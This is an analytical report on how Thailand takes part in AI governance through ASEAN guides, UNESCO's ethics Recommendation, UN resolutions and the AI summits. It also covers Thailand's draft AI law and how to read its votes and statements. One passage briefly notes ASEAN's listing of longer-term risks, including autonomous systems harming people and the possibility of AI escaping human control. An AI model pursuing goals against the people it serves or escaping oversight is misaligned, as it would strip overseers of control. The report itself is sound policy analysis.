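# Thailand's stance on AI in ASEAN and international AI governance

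## Who speaks for Thailand on AI, and in which forums

Thailand belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional bloc that decides by consensus, and to the United Nations and its agency for education, science and culture, UNESCO. It backs voluntary rules for civilian AI in ASEAN and supports global ethical standards through UNESCO and the UN. Its diplomats go further on weapons, asking for regulation and human control over the use of force.

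### Ministries, agencies and ministers

The Ministry of Digital Economy and Society leads on civilian AI. Its minister represents Thailand at the yearly ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting, which endorses the bloc's AI guidance. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which is under the ministry, does much of the everyday work. It issues guidelines, released the draft AI law and runs the AI Governance Practice Centre (AIGPC), which Thailand launched in Bangkok in June 2025 as a regional centre for training and policy exchange. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) lists the centre's tasks as writing guidance that fits both international standards and Thai conditions, tracking risks and AI laws, training staff in government and business, and advising organisations that want to set up their own controls.

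ETDA also hosted AI Governance Week 2026 in Bangkok, a five-day event with speakers from 53 organisations and more than 1,000 people at the venue, according to the agency's press release, *ถอดบทเรียน “AIGW 2026”* (2026). These are the organiser's own figures, and they are evidence that Bangkok can attract participants, but not that those participants agree with Thai policy.

Work with UNESCO involves more of the government. The Bangkok Post reported that the digital ministry, the Education Ministry and the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation co-hosted UNESCO's June 2025 forum on AI ethics in Bangkok. The science ministry is also involved in the national AI plan, which has a pillar on ethical, legal and social questions.

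The Foreign Ministry and its missions in New York and Geneva handle UN resolutions and weapons issues, where a career diplomat rather than a minister often speaks for Thailand. The foreign and digital ministries also appear together, as when the digital minister and Thailand's ambassador to the UN in Geneva attended the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance there on 6 July 2026.

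The split between the digital ministry and the diplomats partly explains why Thailand's statements on AI can sound so different. The ministry wants people and companies to use AI. *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, invited foreign technology firms to build and test AI in Thailand and promised a national "sandbox" for testing governance. A month later he opened a scheme to give up to five million people access to commercial AI tools. The diplomats are talking about military uses of AI. Mahaguna (2026), a counsellor at the New York mission, told the UN Disarmament Commission that Thailand was "alarmed" by the rapid integration of AI and autonomous weapons into military doctrines.

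Thailand had a new government by September 2025, which brought in new digital and foreign ministers. Prasert Jantararuangtong was digital minister in the run-up to the UNESCO forum, and Chaichanok has spoken for the ministry in 2026. Maris Sangiampongsa was still foreign minister when he addressed the Security Council in July 2025, according to The Nation's *Thailand reaffirms peaceful approach to dispute resolution at UNSC*. Sihasak Phuangketkeow held the post by February 2026, according to the Government of Thailand's *Thailand’s Statement at the High-Level Segment of the 61st Session* (2026).

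### The rules at home

At home, Thailand still governs AI mostly by guidance. The digital ministry drew up ethics guidelines in 2019 with Mahidol University and Microsoft Thailand, and the government published a national AI strategy in 2022, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *AI Regulation and Governance in Singapore and Thailand* (2023). Chaichanok was still citing the action plan for 2022–2027 in August 2026, in Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026). The government also released a draft royal decree on AI services in late 2022. ETDA consulted on a draft law in May and June 2025 and planned to submit it to the cabinet by the end of July, as The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reported. Instead, the agency issued a new draft a year later and took comments on it until 14 August 2026, according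 to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. In mid-November Post Today still described ETDA as pushing for the country's first AI law. The cabinet had probably not approved the draft by then. On 20 October ministers reviewed the 39 bills they had approved that were not yet law. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) names all seven that had not yet reached either house, and none concerns AI. The article names only some of the 32 further along, but a bill whose consultation closed in August would have had to move very fast to be among them.

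The draft is much tougher than anything Thailand has supported in ASEAN. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says it would be the country's first comprehensive AI regulation. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes a ban on some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, and duties for "high-risk" systems, which the government would designate by decree. Companies would be liable for damage even without fault, with few defences. Fines would run from 1 million to 5 million baht. Foreign providers with users in Thailand would need a local representative, and a court could order internet providers to block a system whose maker ignored the regulator. Thailand's preference for voluntary rules in the region is therefore not based on an objection to binding AI law in itself.

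Thai caution about such a law nonetheless exists, partly because its rules might be copied from abroad. Orlowski's *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1*, written for the research programme AI Singapore, describes a Bangkok meeting of officials, companies and academics. Participants feared that Thailand would copy the European Union's AI Act, as its data protection law had followed the European one. One complained, in Orlowski's paraphrase, that Thailand acts like a rich country before it is rich. They also doubted that the state had the means or the will to enforce what it passed, in which case strict rules would leave AI under-regulated in practice. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, told the Bangkok Post that Thailand had no such law because the technology was moving fast and too much regulation could disrupt the market. By the time of the 2025 consultation, he was stressing that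 Thailand needed one, according to The Thaiger.

### What each forum can require

A treaty binds a state that has consented to it, usually by ratification. A guide, declaration or recommendation creates no legal duty, though a government that ignores one may harm its reputation. A short Thai speech on conventional weapons mentions both kinds of instrument. In *Statement by Thailand*, Mahaguna (2025) reported that Thailand had cleared more than 99.5 percent of its mined areas under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, a treaty, and welcomed a UN framework on managing ammunition as a "vital voluntary guide". The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of February 2024 and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI are also non-binding.

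Section 178 of Thailand's constitution requires the National Assembly to approve treaties that need a new law or have wide effects on the economy, society or trade. Ministers can endorse a voluntary guide without that approval.

ASEAN countries can make binding law together. In 1995 ten Southeast Asian governments signed the Bangkok Treaty, which makes the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. But ASEAN has no parliament that can impose laws on its members. Article 20 of its charter makes consultation and consensus the basic rule for decisions, so any member, including Thailand, can hold up a text it dislikes. When digital ministers endorse an AI guide, each government remains free to use it, adapt it or ignore it. Some ASEAN economic agreements allow one member to take another before a panel, but a voluntary AI guide creates no obligations for a panel to enforce.

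The UN General Assembly includes every member state and can only make recommendations on matters like AI. Its binding powers concern the UN's own affairs, above all the budget, while the Security Council can order states to act for peace and security. The Assembly's First Committee, which also includes all members, deals with disarmament and votes on drafts before sending them to the full Assembly. The committee's 2025 report lists a draft on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons. Adopting such a text puts no legal limit on any nuclear power. The Assembly can open talks, commission a report or call a conference to negotiate a treaty, which states would then have to join individually.

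Under UNESCO's constitution, conventions bind the states that ratify them, but recommendations are not binding. Members must still submit each recommendation to their competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, and report on what they have done. UNESCO can therefore ask Thailand to report on its AI policy but cannot order Thailand to change it.

The UNESCO Recommendation is voluntary, but Thailand based its own AI guidelines on it. The Bangkok Post reported that the Thai government would require all government agencies to follow those guidelines from 2025.

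### How to read votes, sponsorships and statements

Because so little of this is binding, Thailand's position has to be inferred from what its representatives do in these forums, and some of those acts are much better evidence than others.

A recorded UN vote is hard to dispute. The UN lists states as in favour, against or abstaining, and any state not listed did not take part. But the vote covers the whole text, so a delegation may vote yes and then explain that it dislikes one paragraph, or abstain on that paragraph if the chair puts it to a separate vote. The same draft normally comes up twice, in the First Committee in the autumn and in the full Assembly some weeks later, and a state can change its vote in between.

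When the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, there is no list of each state's position. The adoption shows only that Thailand did not insist on a vote. It may have liked the text or merely found it harmless. Co-sponsorship is better evidence of support, because a state chooses to put its name on the draft, usually before anyone knows how the vote will go. A state that does not co-sponsor may still support the draft. Many states vote for drafts they never sponsored, sometimes because a small mission did not get round to sponsoring them.

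Endorsement works similarly outside the UN's voting rules. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), for example, end with a document that governments may endorse as a political commitment. The list of endorsing countries alone doesn't show whether a missing country refused, stayed away, or was waiting for an answer from its capital.

Attending a forum is even weaker evidence of Thailand's position. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. *Thailand attending an opening ceremony of the Inaugural Global Dialogue* (2026), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports the call at some length but gives no Thai view of it, so it does not show that Thailand supports a ban.

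A national statement, delivered as a speech, is the best guide to how a government wants to phrase its position, but it takes little effort to make. The omission of a topic is weak evidence of the government's position, because speaking time is short. Mahaguna's 2025 speech had a three-minute limit, after which the organisers would mute the microphone, and its 377 words also had to cover landmines, ammunition and small arms.

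Thai statements on disarmament usually align the country with group statements before giving its own remarks. On 9 April 2026 Mahaguna first aligned Thailand with Indonesia's speech for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing states, and the Philippines' speech for ASEAN. She then made remarks "in our national capacity", including a call for meaningful human control over the use of force. That call is Thailand's own wording and can be quoted as such. Vichankaiyakij (2025), Thailand's deputy permanent representative, had used nearly the same alignment sentence a year earlier, under the previous government, and Thailand (2026) repeated it at a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty three weeks after Mahaguna's speech.

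A government that aligns with a group accepts the general line of a text that many governments had to agree on, but it does not necessarily demand everything in it. In October 2025 Cambodia's ambassador, Chhea Keo, speaking for ASEAN on autonomous weapons, called for continued dialogue, including on the development of a "legally-binding instrument" (Keo, 2025). Mahaguna aligned Thailand with ASEAN the next day, but in her own remarks she spoke of an "urgent need for effective regulation" and did not mention a treaty. Only weeks earlier, Thai and Cambodian ministers had been in US-led talks about the ceasefire between their two countries, according to The Nation's *Thailand Seeks Return to Global Stage as Foreign Minister Leads UN Push*.

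## Voluntary AI rules in ASEAN and Thailand's part in them

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the bloc's first common guidance on AI, the ASEAN Guide, in Singapore in February 2024. Most of the guide is for companies and other organisations that build or use AI, with shorter chapters for governments (ASEAN, 2024). It covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify, recommend or predict, in commercial and non-military or dual-use applications. (ASEAN's defence ministers have made a separate statement on military AI.) The guide does not cover generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, although one chapter lists six risks and recommends further guidance on them.

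### Principles, framework and template

The Guide has seven principles. Transparency and explainability mean telling people when AI is in use and explaining its decisions in terms they can understand. Fairness and equity mean checking that a system does not deepen existing discrimination. Security and safety cover attacks and accidents, while robustness and reliability cover faulty inputs and changing conditions. Human-centricity rules out manipulative design, such as default settings that work against the user. Privacy and data governance mean following data protection law. Accountability and integrity make the organisation that uses a system answerable for the system's decisions.

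A four-part framework for applying these principles covers internal governance, the level of human involvement, day-to-day operations, and communication with the people affected. ASEAN distinguishes three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human "over the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone, as when a shopping site picks products to show. An organisation chooses a level by estimating how likely and how severe harm would be.

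An annex contains a risk assessment template of about forty questions, which the organisation answers for itself. Most questions come with suggested practices, but a few, including whether the data are up to date, are marked only "N.A."

### A Thai bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose a Thai bank builds a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Before collecting data, it would write down the model's purpose, name the managers responsible and estimate the possible harm. A wrong refusal could cause a family to lose a house or a small shop to close, so the bank would probably rate the severity as high. ASEAN recommends a human in the loop for such systems, so the model would make a recommendation and a loan officer who understood the main factors behind it would decide. The officer would also have to resist "automation bias", the habit of accepting the model's recommendations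 because they are usually right.

ASEAN provides no formula for estimating harm because harm differs from sector to sector. A bank that wanted to automate everything could rate the harm as low, let the model refuse people by itself, and still claim to have followed the procedure.

The bank would next examine its data. If its past customers were mostly salaried workers in Bangkok, the model might misjudge farmers and market traders. The bank might also leave ethnicity out of the data but keep an address that correlates with it. ASEAN advises against using protected characteristics to make decisions, but recommends using them afterwards to test whether the results are unfair. The bank would therefore compare results across groups, using data it had not used for training, and repeat the test after launch as incomes and borrowing habits changed.

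Loan applicants should know that AI was involved and be able to have a refusal reviewed. One kind of explanation in the Guide is a counterfactual: the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's average debt had been 15 percent lower. For someone with an average debt of 200,000 baht, 170,000 baht would have been low enough.

The bank faces no penalty under the Guide if it does none of this. It does not have to send the template to anyone, and no authority checks its answers. It must still obey existing law, including Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019. Thailand's draft AI law could add duties if the government designated credit scoring as high-risk.

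### How much of the Guide is Thai

ASEAN credits the Guide to all its member states together. Because the bloc decides by consensus, Thailand must at least have accepted the text, but there is little record of Thailand contributing to it.

Singapore's influence is much easier to trace. The risk template adapts one from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, as the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* also points out. ASEAN recommends Singaporean testing tools and cites Singaporean training courses. Three of the six use cases are from Singapore: a health start-up, the government's Smart Nation Group and the Ministry of Education. The others are the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, the Indonesian platform Gojek and the accounting firm EY, so none is Thai. Thai officials may have done more in the drafting meetings, but no public evidence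 supports crediting Thailand with the Guide's approach.

### The Bangkok meeting of January 2025

Thailand chaired the next digital ministers' meeting, in Bangkok on 16–17 January 2025, under its then digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong. It was probably just Thailand's turn, because the meeting moved in alphabetical order from Singapore to Thailand to Viet Nam and is due in Brunei, back at the start of the alphabet, in January 2027. The chairmanship alone is therefore poor evidence of Thai leadership on AI.

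Prasert himself emphasised fraud. According to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN members agree to build safe digital environment*, he said the participants had agreed that online fraud and call-centre gangs were urgent issues that needed collective effort. The first three of the 14 points in ASEAN's *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) concern scams. In these points, the ministers agreed to develop common recommendations, cooperate against cross-border crime syndicates, and coordinate with online platforms and banking authorities. The Nation's *Digital future of ASEAN takes shape at Bangkok meeting* reported that the perpetrators often operate from Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, and that members proposed a joint early warning system.

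AI makes this problem worse. As ASEAN had warned a year earlier, generative AI removes the spelling mistakes that used to help people recognise phishing emails, and it can convincingly imitate real people.

The declaration's AI provisions mainly concern a new working group on AI governance, which the 2024 Guide had recommended. The ministers widened the group's responsibilities to include AI safety, laws, regulations and standards. The group could therefore draft binding rules one day, but the declaration does not commit anyone to them.

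### The Expanded Guide

At the same meeting the ministers welcomed the Expanded Guide, in which ASEAN took up generative AI. It has nine policy areas.

| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
| --- | --- |
| Accountability | Agree on how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility |
| Data | Share datasets in regional languages and coordinate on personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines and settle what developers should disclose |
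| Incident reporting | Agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to track it |
| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Encourage rewards for finding flaws and share information on attacks |
| Content provenance | Share methods for identifying where content came from |
| Safety and alignment research | Bring researchers and national AI safety institutes together |
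| AI for public good | Collect examples of responsible use and educate the public |

Content provenance is most directly relevant to Thailand's worry about scams. A developer can hide a digital watermark in a picture or attach a cryptographically protected record of its origin to the file. ASEAN acknowledges that people can alter some watermarks and remove some records, so it recommends policies and enforcement alongside the technology. Even a perfect system would do little to stop fraudsters who use tools that add no label, unless people learn to distrust unlabelled material.

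Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. ASEAN lists several longer-term dangers under "future consideration", including help with biological weapons and autonomous systems that pursue their goals in ways that harm people. It reported a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human control, but that assessment is nearly two years old, which is a long time in this field. ASEAN's proposed role is modest and consists of organising meetings where researchers share their work and identify regional priorities.

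The Expanded Guide is even less like a rulebook than the first guide. It makes recommendations to regional policymakers but none to national ones. If the Thai bank added a chatbot to answer questions about refused loans, its staff would find a discussion of how the seven principles apply to generative AI, but no new template to fill in.

One of the four use cases is ThaiLLM, an open-source language model for Thai, led by the government's Big Data Institute with about US$3 million of public money. Its backers want to lower costs for Thai start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign models trained mostly on English. The case is useful evidence of what Thailand wants from AI, but it concerns building a model and does not show a Thai organisation using the ASEAN Guide to assess risks. The consulting firm Accenture's case comes closer, since it describes risk assessments, staff training and deliberate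 attempts to make systems misbehave. Accenture's experts also advised on the Expanded Guide.

### The working group and the AI Safety Network

A year later, in Hanoi, the digital ministers noted the working group's progress. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) describes the group's job as supporting the senior officials who coordinate ASEAN's work on AI, including their dealings with industry and foreign partners. ASEAN's leaders had declared an ASEAN AI Safety Network at their October 2025 summit, but in January 2026 members still had to put it into operation. The ministers' statement mentions no power to inspect companies or compel governments.

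The ministers also noted recommendations from a public-private dialogue on AI. These are designed as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", so each member can select the actions that suit its priorities and institutions. The ministers launched a digital masterplan running to 2030 and adopted a declaration that especially emphasises digital cooperation within the bloc, according to The Star's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting adopts Hanoi Declaration on digital cooperation* (2026). ASEAN also has a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, but it does not appear in the ministers' statement.

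The only Thai activity listed in ASEAN's Hanoi statement is a workshop on scams, which Thailand hosted in Bangkok in August 2025 with American partners. The statement omits the AIGPC, which Thailand had launched as a regional centre seven months before the meeting. A joint statement cannot list everything, but Thailand's visible contribution to the digital ministers' work that year was again about fraud.

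### DEFA and its provisions on AI

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is binding. Thailand chaired the negotiations, which began in September 2023, and ASEAN members signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. The agreement is due to enter into force in mid-May 2027, 180 days after signing. A trade treaty this broad probably also needs the Thai National Assembly's approval.

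The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement's provisions on AI seem much softer than its legal status suggests. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), a summary by Japan's trade promotion agency from a year before the signing, describes both a framework for cooperation on the ethical development of AI and protection against forced disclosure of source code. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *ASEAN member states conclude negotiations on landmark Digital Economy Framework Agreement* also lists AI and source code among the new areas covered.

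Governments can cooperate on ethics without requiring anything of companies. The source-code protection may have more force, and it restricts governments. If the Thai bank had bought its credit model from a firm in Singapore, a Thai regulator investigating unfair refusals might want to see the code. Such clauses commonly make exceptions for regulators and courts, so the regulator's powers would depend on the exact wording.

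The negotiators had substantially concluded the agreement by November 2025, about two years after the talks began. Chairing the talks took far more work than hosting a two-day meeting, and it is Thailand's clearest contribution to regional digital rules. But the talks were mainly about trade, and a chair has to find wording that every member can accept, so Thailand's role as chair is weak evidence of what it wanted on AI.

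### Should the rules be binding?

Unequal capacity is a good reason for voluntary rules. In a July 2024 business bulletin, ASEAN (2024) counted six members with national AI policies. Singapore had issued 25 governance initiatives, while Viet Nam, Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had strategies. The count did not include Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar, the other four members at the time. A government could not enforce a binding duty to test credit models for bias, for example, without officials able to check the tests. Participants at the Bangkok roundtable that Orlowski described had the same worry about Thailand.

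ASEAN decides by consensus, so a member that fears driving away foreign technology firms can block a strict text, and Thailand has been courting such firms. Without a voluntary guide, ASEAN would probably have had no guide at all in 2024. A voluntary guide at least gives companies similar expectations across the region. It is also quick to update. The ministers followed the ASEAN Guide with the Expanded Guide eleven months later, about a third of the time DEFA took to reach signature.

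An obvious objection to the Guide is that compliance is voluntary. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which has enforceable obligations. Careful banks may welcome the Guide's template, but careless ones, whose customers most need protection, have little reason to use it. The published use cases do not answer this objection, because they describe organisations that already had controls before the Guide came out. The Singaporean health start-up, for example, had aligned its practices with Singapore's own framework.

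Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that guidance may gain legal force later. ASEAN suggests that organisations buying AI include duties to supply information in their contracts with developers, which courts can enforce. It also encourages governments to refer to the Guide when they make policy, and members can add stricter rules at home, as Thailand plans to do. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on a buyer or government taking one of these steps.

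DEFA makes the argument from unequal capacity less convincing. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the pact reflects members' differing readiness, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). Cepeda explains that countries that are ready can start on an initiative while others join later. ASEAN could do the same with a narrow duty on AI, such as reporting serious incidents or offering human review of a refused loan. Getting every government to want such a duty is harder, and the digital ministers' statements from Bangkok and Hanoi record no Thai proposal for one.

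Evidence that Thai organisations use the ASEAN Guide is also thin. Four months after the Guide was endorsed, *From paper to practice* (Fong, 2024) discussed how to use it, but neither ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2025) nor its successor from Hanoi gives adoption figures for any country. The ASEAN Guide and Thailand's national AI guidelines both draw on the UNESCO Recommendation, so a Thai agency that follows the national guidelines may do much of what the ASEAN Guide recommends without having read it.

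## Common ethical standards through UNESCO, the UN and the AI summits

The UNESCO Recommendation is the closest thing Thai AI policy has to a common source. UNESCO's members adopted it in 2021, and all 194 now endorse it, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025). The text starts from human rights, human dignity and care for the environment. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, and recommends action in 11 policy areas, including education, health, culture and work. Under its more specific provisions, for example, governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

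In the foreword to UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), the UNESCO official Lidia Brito wrote that the Recommendation's policy actions rest on a belief that "light-touch regulation" is insufficient. In ASEAN, Thailand supports very light rules. It can support both those rules and the Recommendation because neither is binding, but UNESCO's view fits better with the domestic AI law that ETDA is drafting.

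### How the readiness assessment works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* describes two tools as the core of the Recommendation's implementation. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system, while the readiness assessment examines a whole country under five headings: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. For the readiness assessment, a national team collects statistics and documents, consults people outside government, and writes a report with recommendations. UNESCO then uses the gaps the report identifies to decide what help to offer. The Nation reported that more than 70 countries have taken up the method, including seven of the ten countries then in ASEAN.

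In Thailand, the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center, a state research centre, led the work with funding from the European Union. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a think tank, ran consultations and helped write the recommendations. The team drew on surveys, workshops and interviews with more than 30 institutions. This was not an independent audit, because a state body gathered much of the evidence about the state, but the findings are still unflattering.

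### What Thailand's assessment found

UNESCO found that the Personal Data Protection Act gives people no explicit right to object to automated decisions, such as a loan refusal by the Thai bank's credit model. Few people would know how to use such a right. In one survey that UNESCO cites, about 88 percent of respondents had heard of the act, but under 4 percent understood it well.

The government's own use of AI has similar gaps. Agencies do not have to tell citizens when AI plays a part in a decision about them. A special committee must approve government computer projects above 100 million baht, but it considers only technical feasibility and cost, not human rights. The state's digital academy teaches only IT staff, and its courses omit AI ethics. Most government AI tools work in Central Thai, which puts speakers of minority languages at a disadvantage. Thailand also has no established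 system for testing, auditing or certifying AI. TDRI's *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025) adds that more than 28,000 government datasets are public, but their quality is uneven and few people reuse them.

Among companies, 18 percent used AI and another 74 percent were preparing to. The country was short of about 80,000 AI professionals.

UNESCO gave each recommendation a timeline and a priority. The high-priority ones, set for 2025–2026, include a national framework for assessing AI risks, facilities for testing AI, proper evaluation of the national AI strategy, and AI ethics in schools and civil service training. The right to object to automated decisions and appeal against them has a low priority and a timeline running to 2030, as do guidelines for buying AI for public services. This order is odd for a report on ethics, since these two measures would do the most to help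 a person treated unfairly by an AI system. UNESCO may have prioritised what Thailand could do quickly.

The first period ends this month. The AI law's duties for high-risk systems would supply part of the risk framework, but the law is still a draft. UNESCO also recommended a second readiness assessment after the national strategy ends in 2027.

### The Bangkok forum of June 2025

Thailand hosted UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI on 24–27 June 2025. IPST's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025), a Thai government press release, puts attendance at 104 countries, while UNESCO counted more than 1,200 participants from 88 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. UNESCO's figure is probably more reliable, because the Thai release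 came out on the forum's second day and may have counted people who registered but did not come. The Thaiger reported that 35 ministers attended.

Paetongtarn Shinawatra, then prime minister, gave the opening speech. Her goals were to spread AI's benefits, prevent misuse such as deepfakes and disinformation, and protect workers. She said Thailand had committed more than US$15.4 billion to core infrastructure and $61 million to an open-source AI platform and a national data centre, and aimed to have 10 million AI users, 90,000 professionals and 50,000 developers.

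The target for professionals roughly matches the shortage in the readiness assessment. The infrastructure figure, about 500 billion baht, is harder to interpret. Much of the money is probably private, since UNESCO's report mentions 240 billion baht in applications for foreign data-centre and cloud projects in 2024 alone. The economic value promised in the press release, at least 4 billion baht from AI initiatives by 2027, is less than one percent of the infrastructure sum, so the two figures can hardly describe the same programme.

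Thailand pledged to run the AIGPC as a regional centre and to build a tool to track how UNESCO's members were applying the Recommendation.

UNESCO launched two networks in Bangkok, one for civil society and academia and one for the authorities that supervise AI. Luxembourg's data protection authority sent an official to a closed session of the supervisors' network, where members discussed its aims, the benefits of joining and their priorities (CNPD, 2025). Such a network could help regulators who deal with the same companies. Thailand was an unusual place to launch the supervisors' network because the country had no AI law for an authority to enforce.

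### What the AIGPC is and what it has done

The readiness assessment had recommended a centre of this kind. UNESCO suggested building it on ETDA's existing expertise and developing it into a "Category 2 Centre". Such a centre works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of UNESCO, and the host country normally pays for it. UNESCO's governing bodies must approve the status.

The AIGPC does not have that status yet. IPST reported that Paetongtarn and UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, agreed in Bangkok to designate it a "UNESCO Regional Partner" for applying the Recommendation. ETDA expects the Category 2 process to run until early 2028, with feasibility studies, committee reviews and an evaluation by UNESCO, according to its release *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (Thailand4, 2026).

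According to the same release, ETDA was still turning its older AI Governance Center into the AIGPC and restructuring its work for the regional role a year after the June 2025 launch, which makes the launch look premature. The planned services range from readiness, risk and impact assessments to monitoring AI systems in use. ETDA also wants to help neighbouring countries adapt AI governance to their own laws and capacities instead of copying one country's model. Participants at the Bangkok roundtable that Orlowski described had wanted the same for Thailand.

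By late 2026 the centre's clearest product was its annual conference, held on 29 June during AI Governance Week. IRCAI (2026), a research centre in Slovenia that already works under UNESCO's auspices, sent a speaker to a panel on putting global frameworks into practice. The older centre had also written guidance for executives and for organisations using generative AI. This work is useful, but nearly all of it is for Thai organisations. ETDA's release gives no figures for foreign officials trained or governments advised, and does not mention the tool for tracking UNESCO's members.

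### Sponsorship and votes at the General Assembly

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on civilian AI, one led by the United States and one by China. Thailand co-sponsored both.

The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), links safe AI to sustainable development and emphasises human rights, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. The Chinese text, the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping developing countries acquire the skills and means to use AI. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, also without a vote.

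Thailand did not have to balance the United States against China to sponsor both the American and Chinese drafts, because each country co-sponsored the other's. The Chinese draft had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

Singapore was the only ASEAN member among the 55 original sponsors of the American draft. Cambodia, Indonesia and Laos were among the 28 original sponsors of the Chinese draft. Unlike these four countries, Thailand was not an original sponsor of either draft and joined both later as an additional sponsor.

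On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel has 40 members and summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report. Its remit excludes military AI. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others, and it cannot make rules. According to the Assembly's records, its president submitted the draft, so there is no list of sponsoring countries. As before, the Assembly adopted the text without a vote, so Thailand's own view was not recorded.

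Agreement broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Thailand therefore either voted in favour or was among the roughly 70 members that did not vote. Uruguay spoke in support of fair inclusion for developing countries on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes Thailand.

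At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Thailand's digital minister, Chaichanok, warned against fragmented AI governance and called for "interoperable approaches", meaning national rules that differ but can work together. He offered Thailand as a "trusted convener" between regions and as an "AI Governance Sandbox" where governments, companies, academics and civil society could try out governance frameworks, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Thailand's statement at the High-level Governmental Plenary* (2026). A sandbox normally lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. Chaichanok proposed testing the rules as well, but the ministry's summary does not name any rule, partner or date.

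### The AI summits

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The hosts choose whom to invite, so a country's absence from an early summit may reflect their choice more than the country's policy.

| Summit | Did Thailand attend? | Did Thailand sign the main text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | No | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Not confirmed | No |
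| Paris, February 2025 | Probably | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Thailand was not on the UK government's list of countries represented at Bletchley, though Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore were. Ten countries and the European Union signed the main Seoul declaration, and Singapore was the only Southeast Asian signatory.

Thailand signed the Paris summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). China also signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Many American allies signed too, including Japan, Australia and most of Europe, so Thailand's signature does not by itself suggest a move towards Beijing. Thailand also had its own reason to sign, since the statement names the upcoming Bangkok forum as one of the next milestones in AI governance.

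Whether Thailand is on the New Delhi list is less clear. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. If Thailand endorsed the declaration that month, it was among the first 86 countries.

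### The case for universal forums

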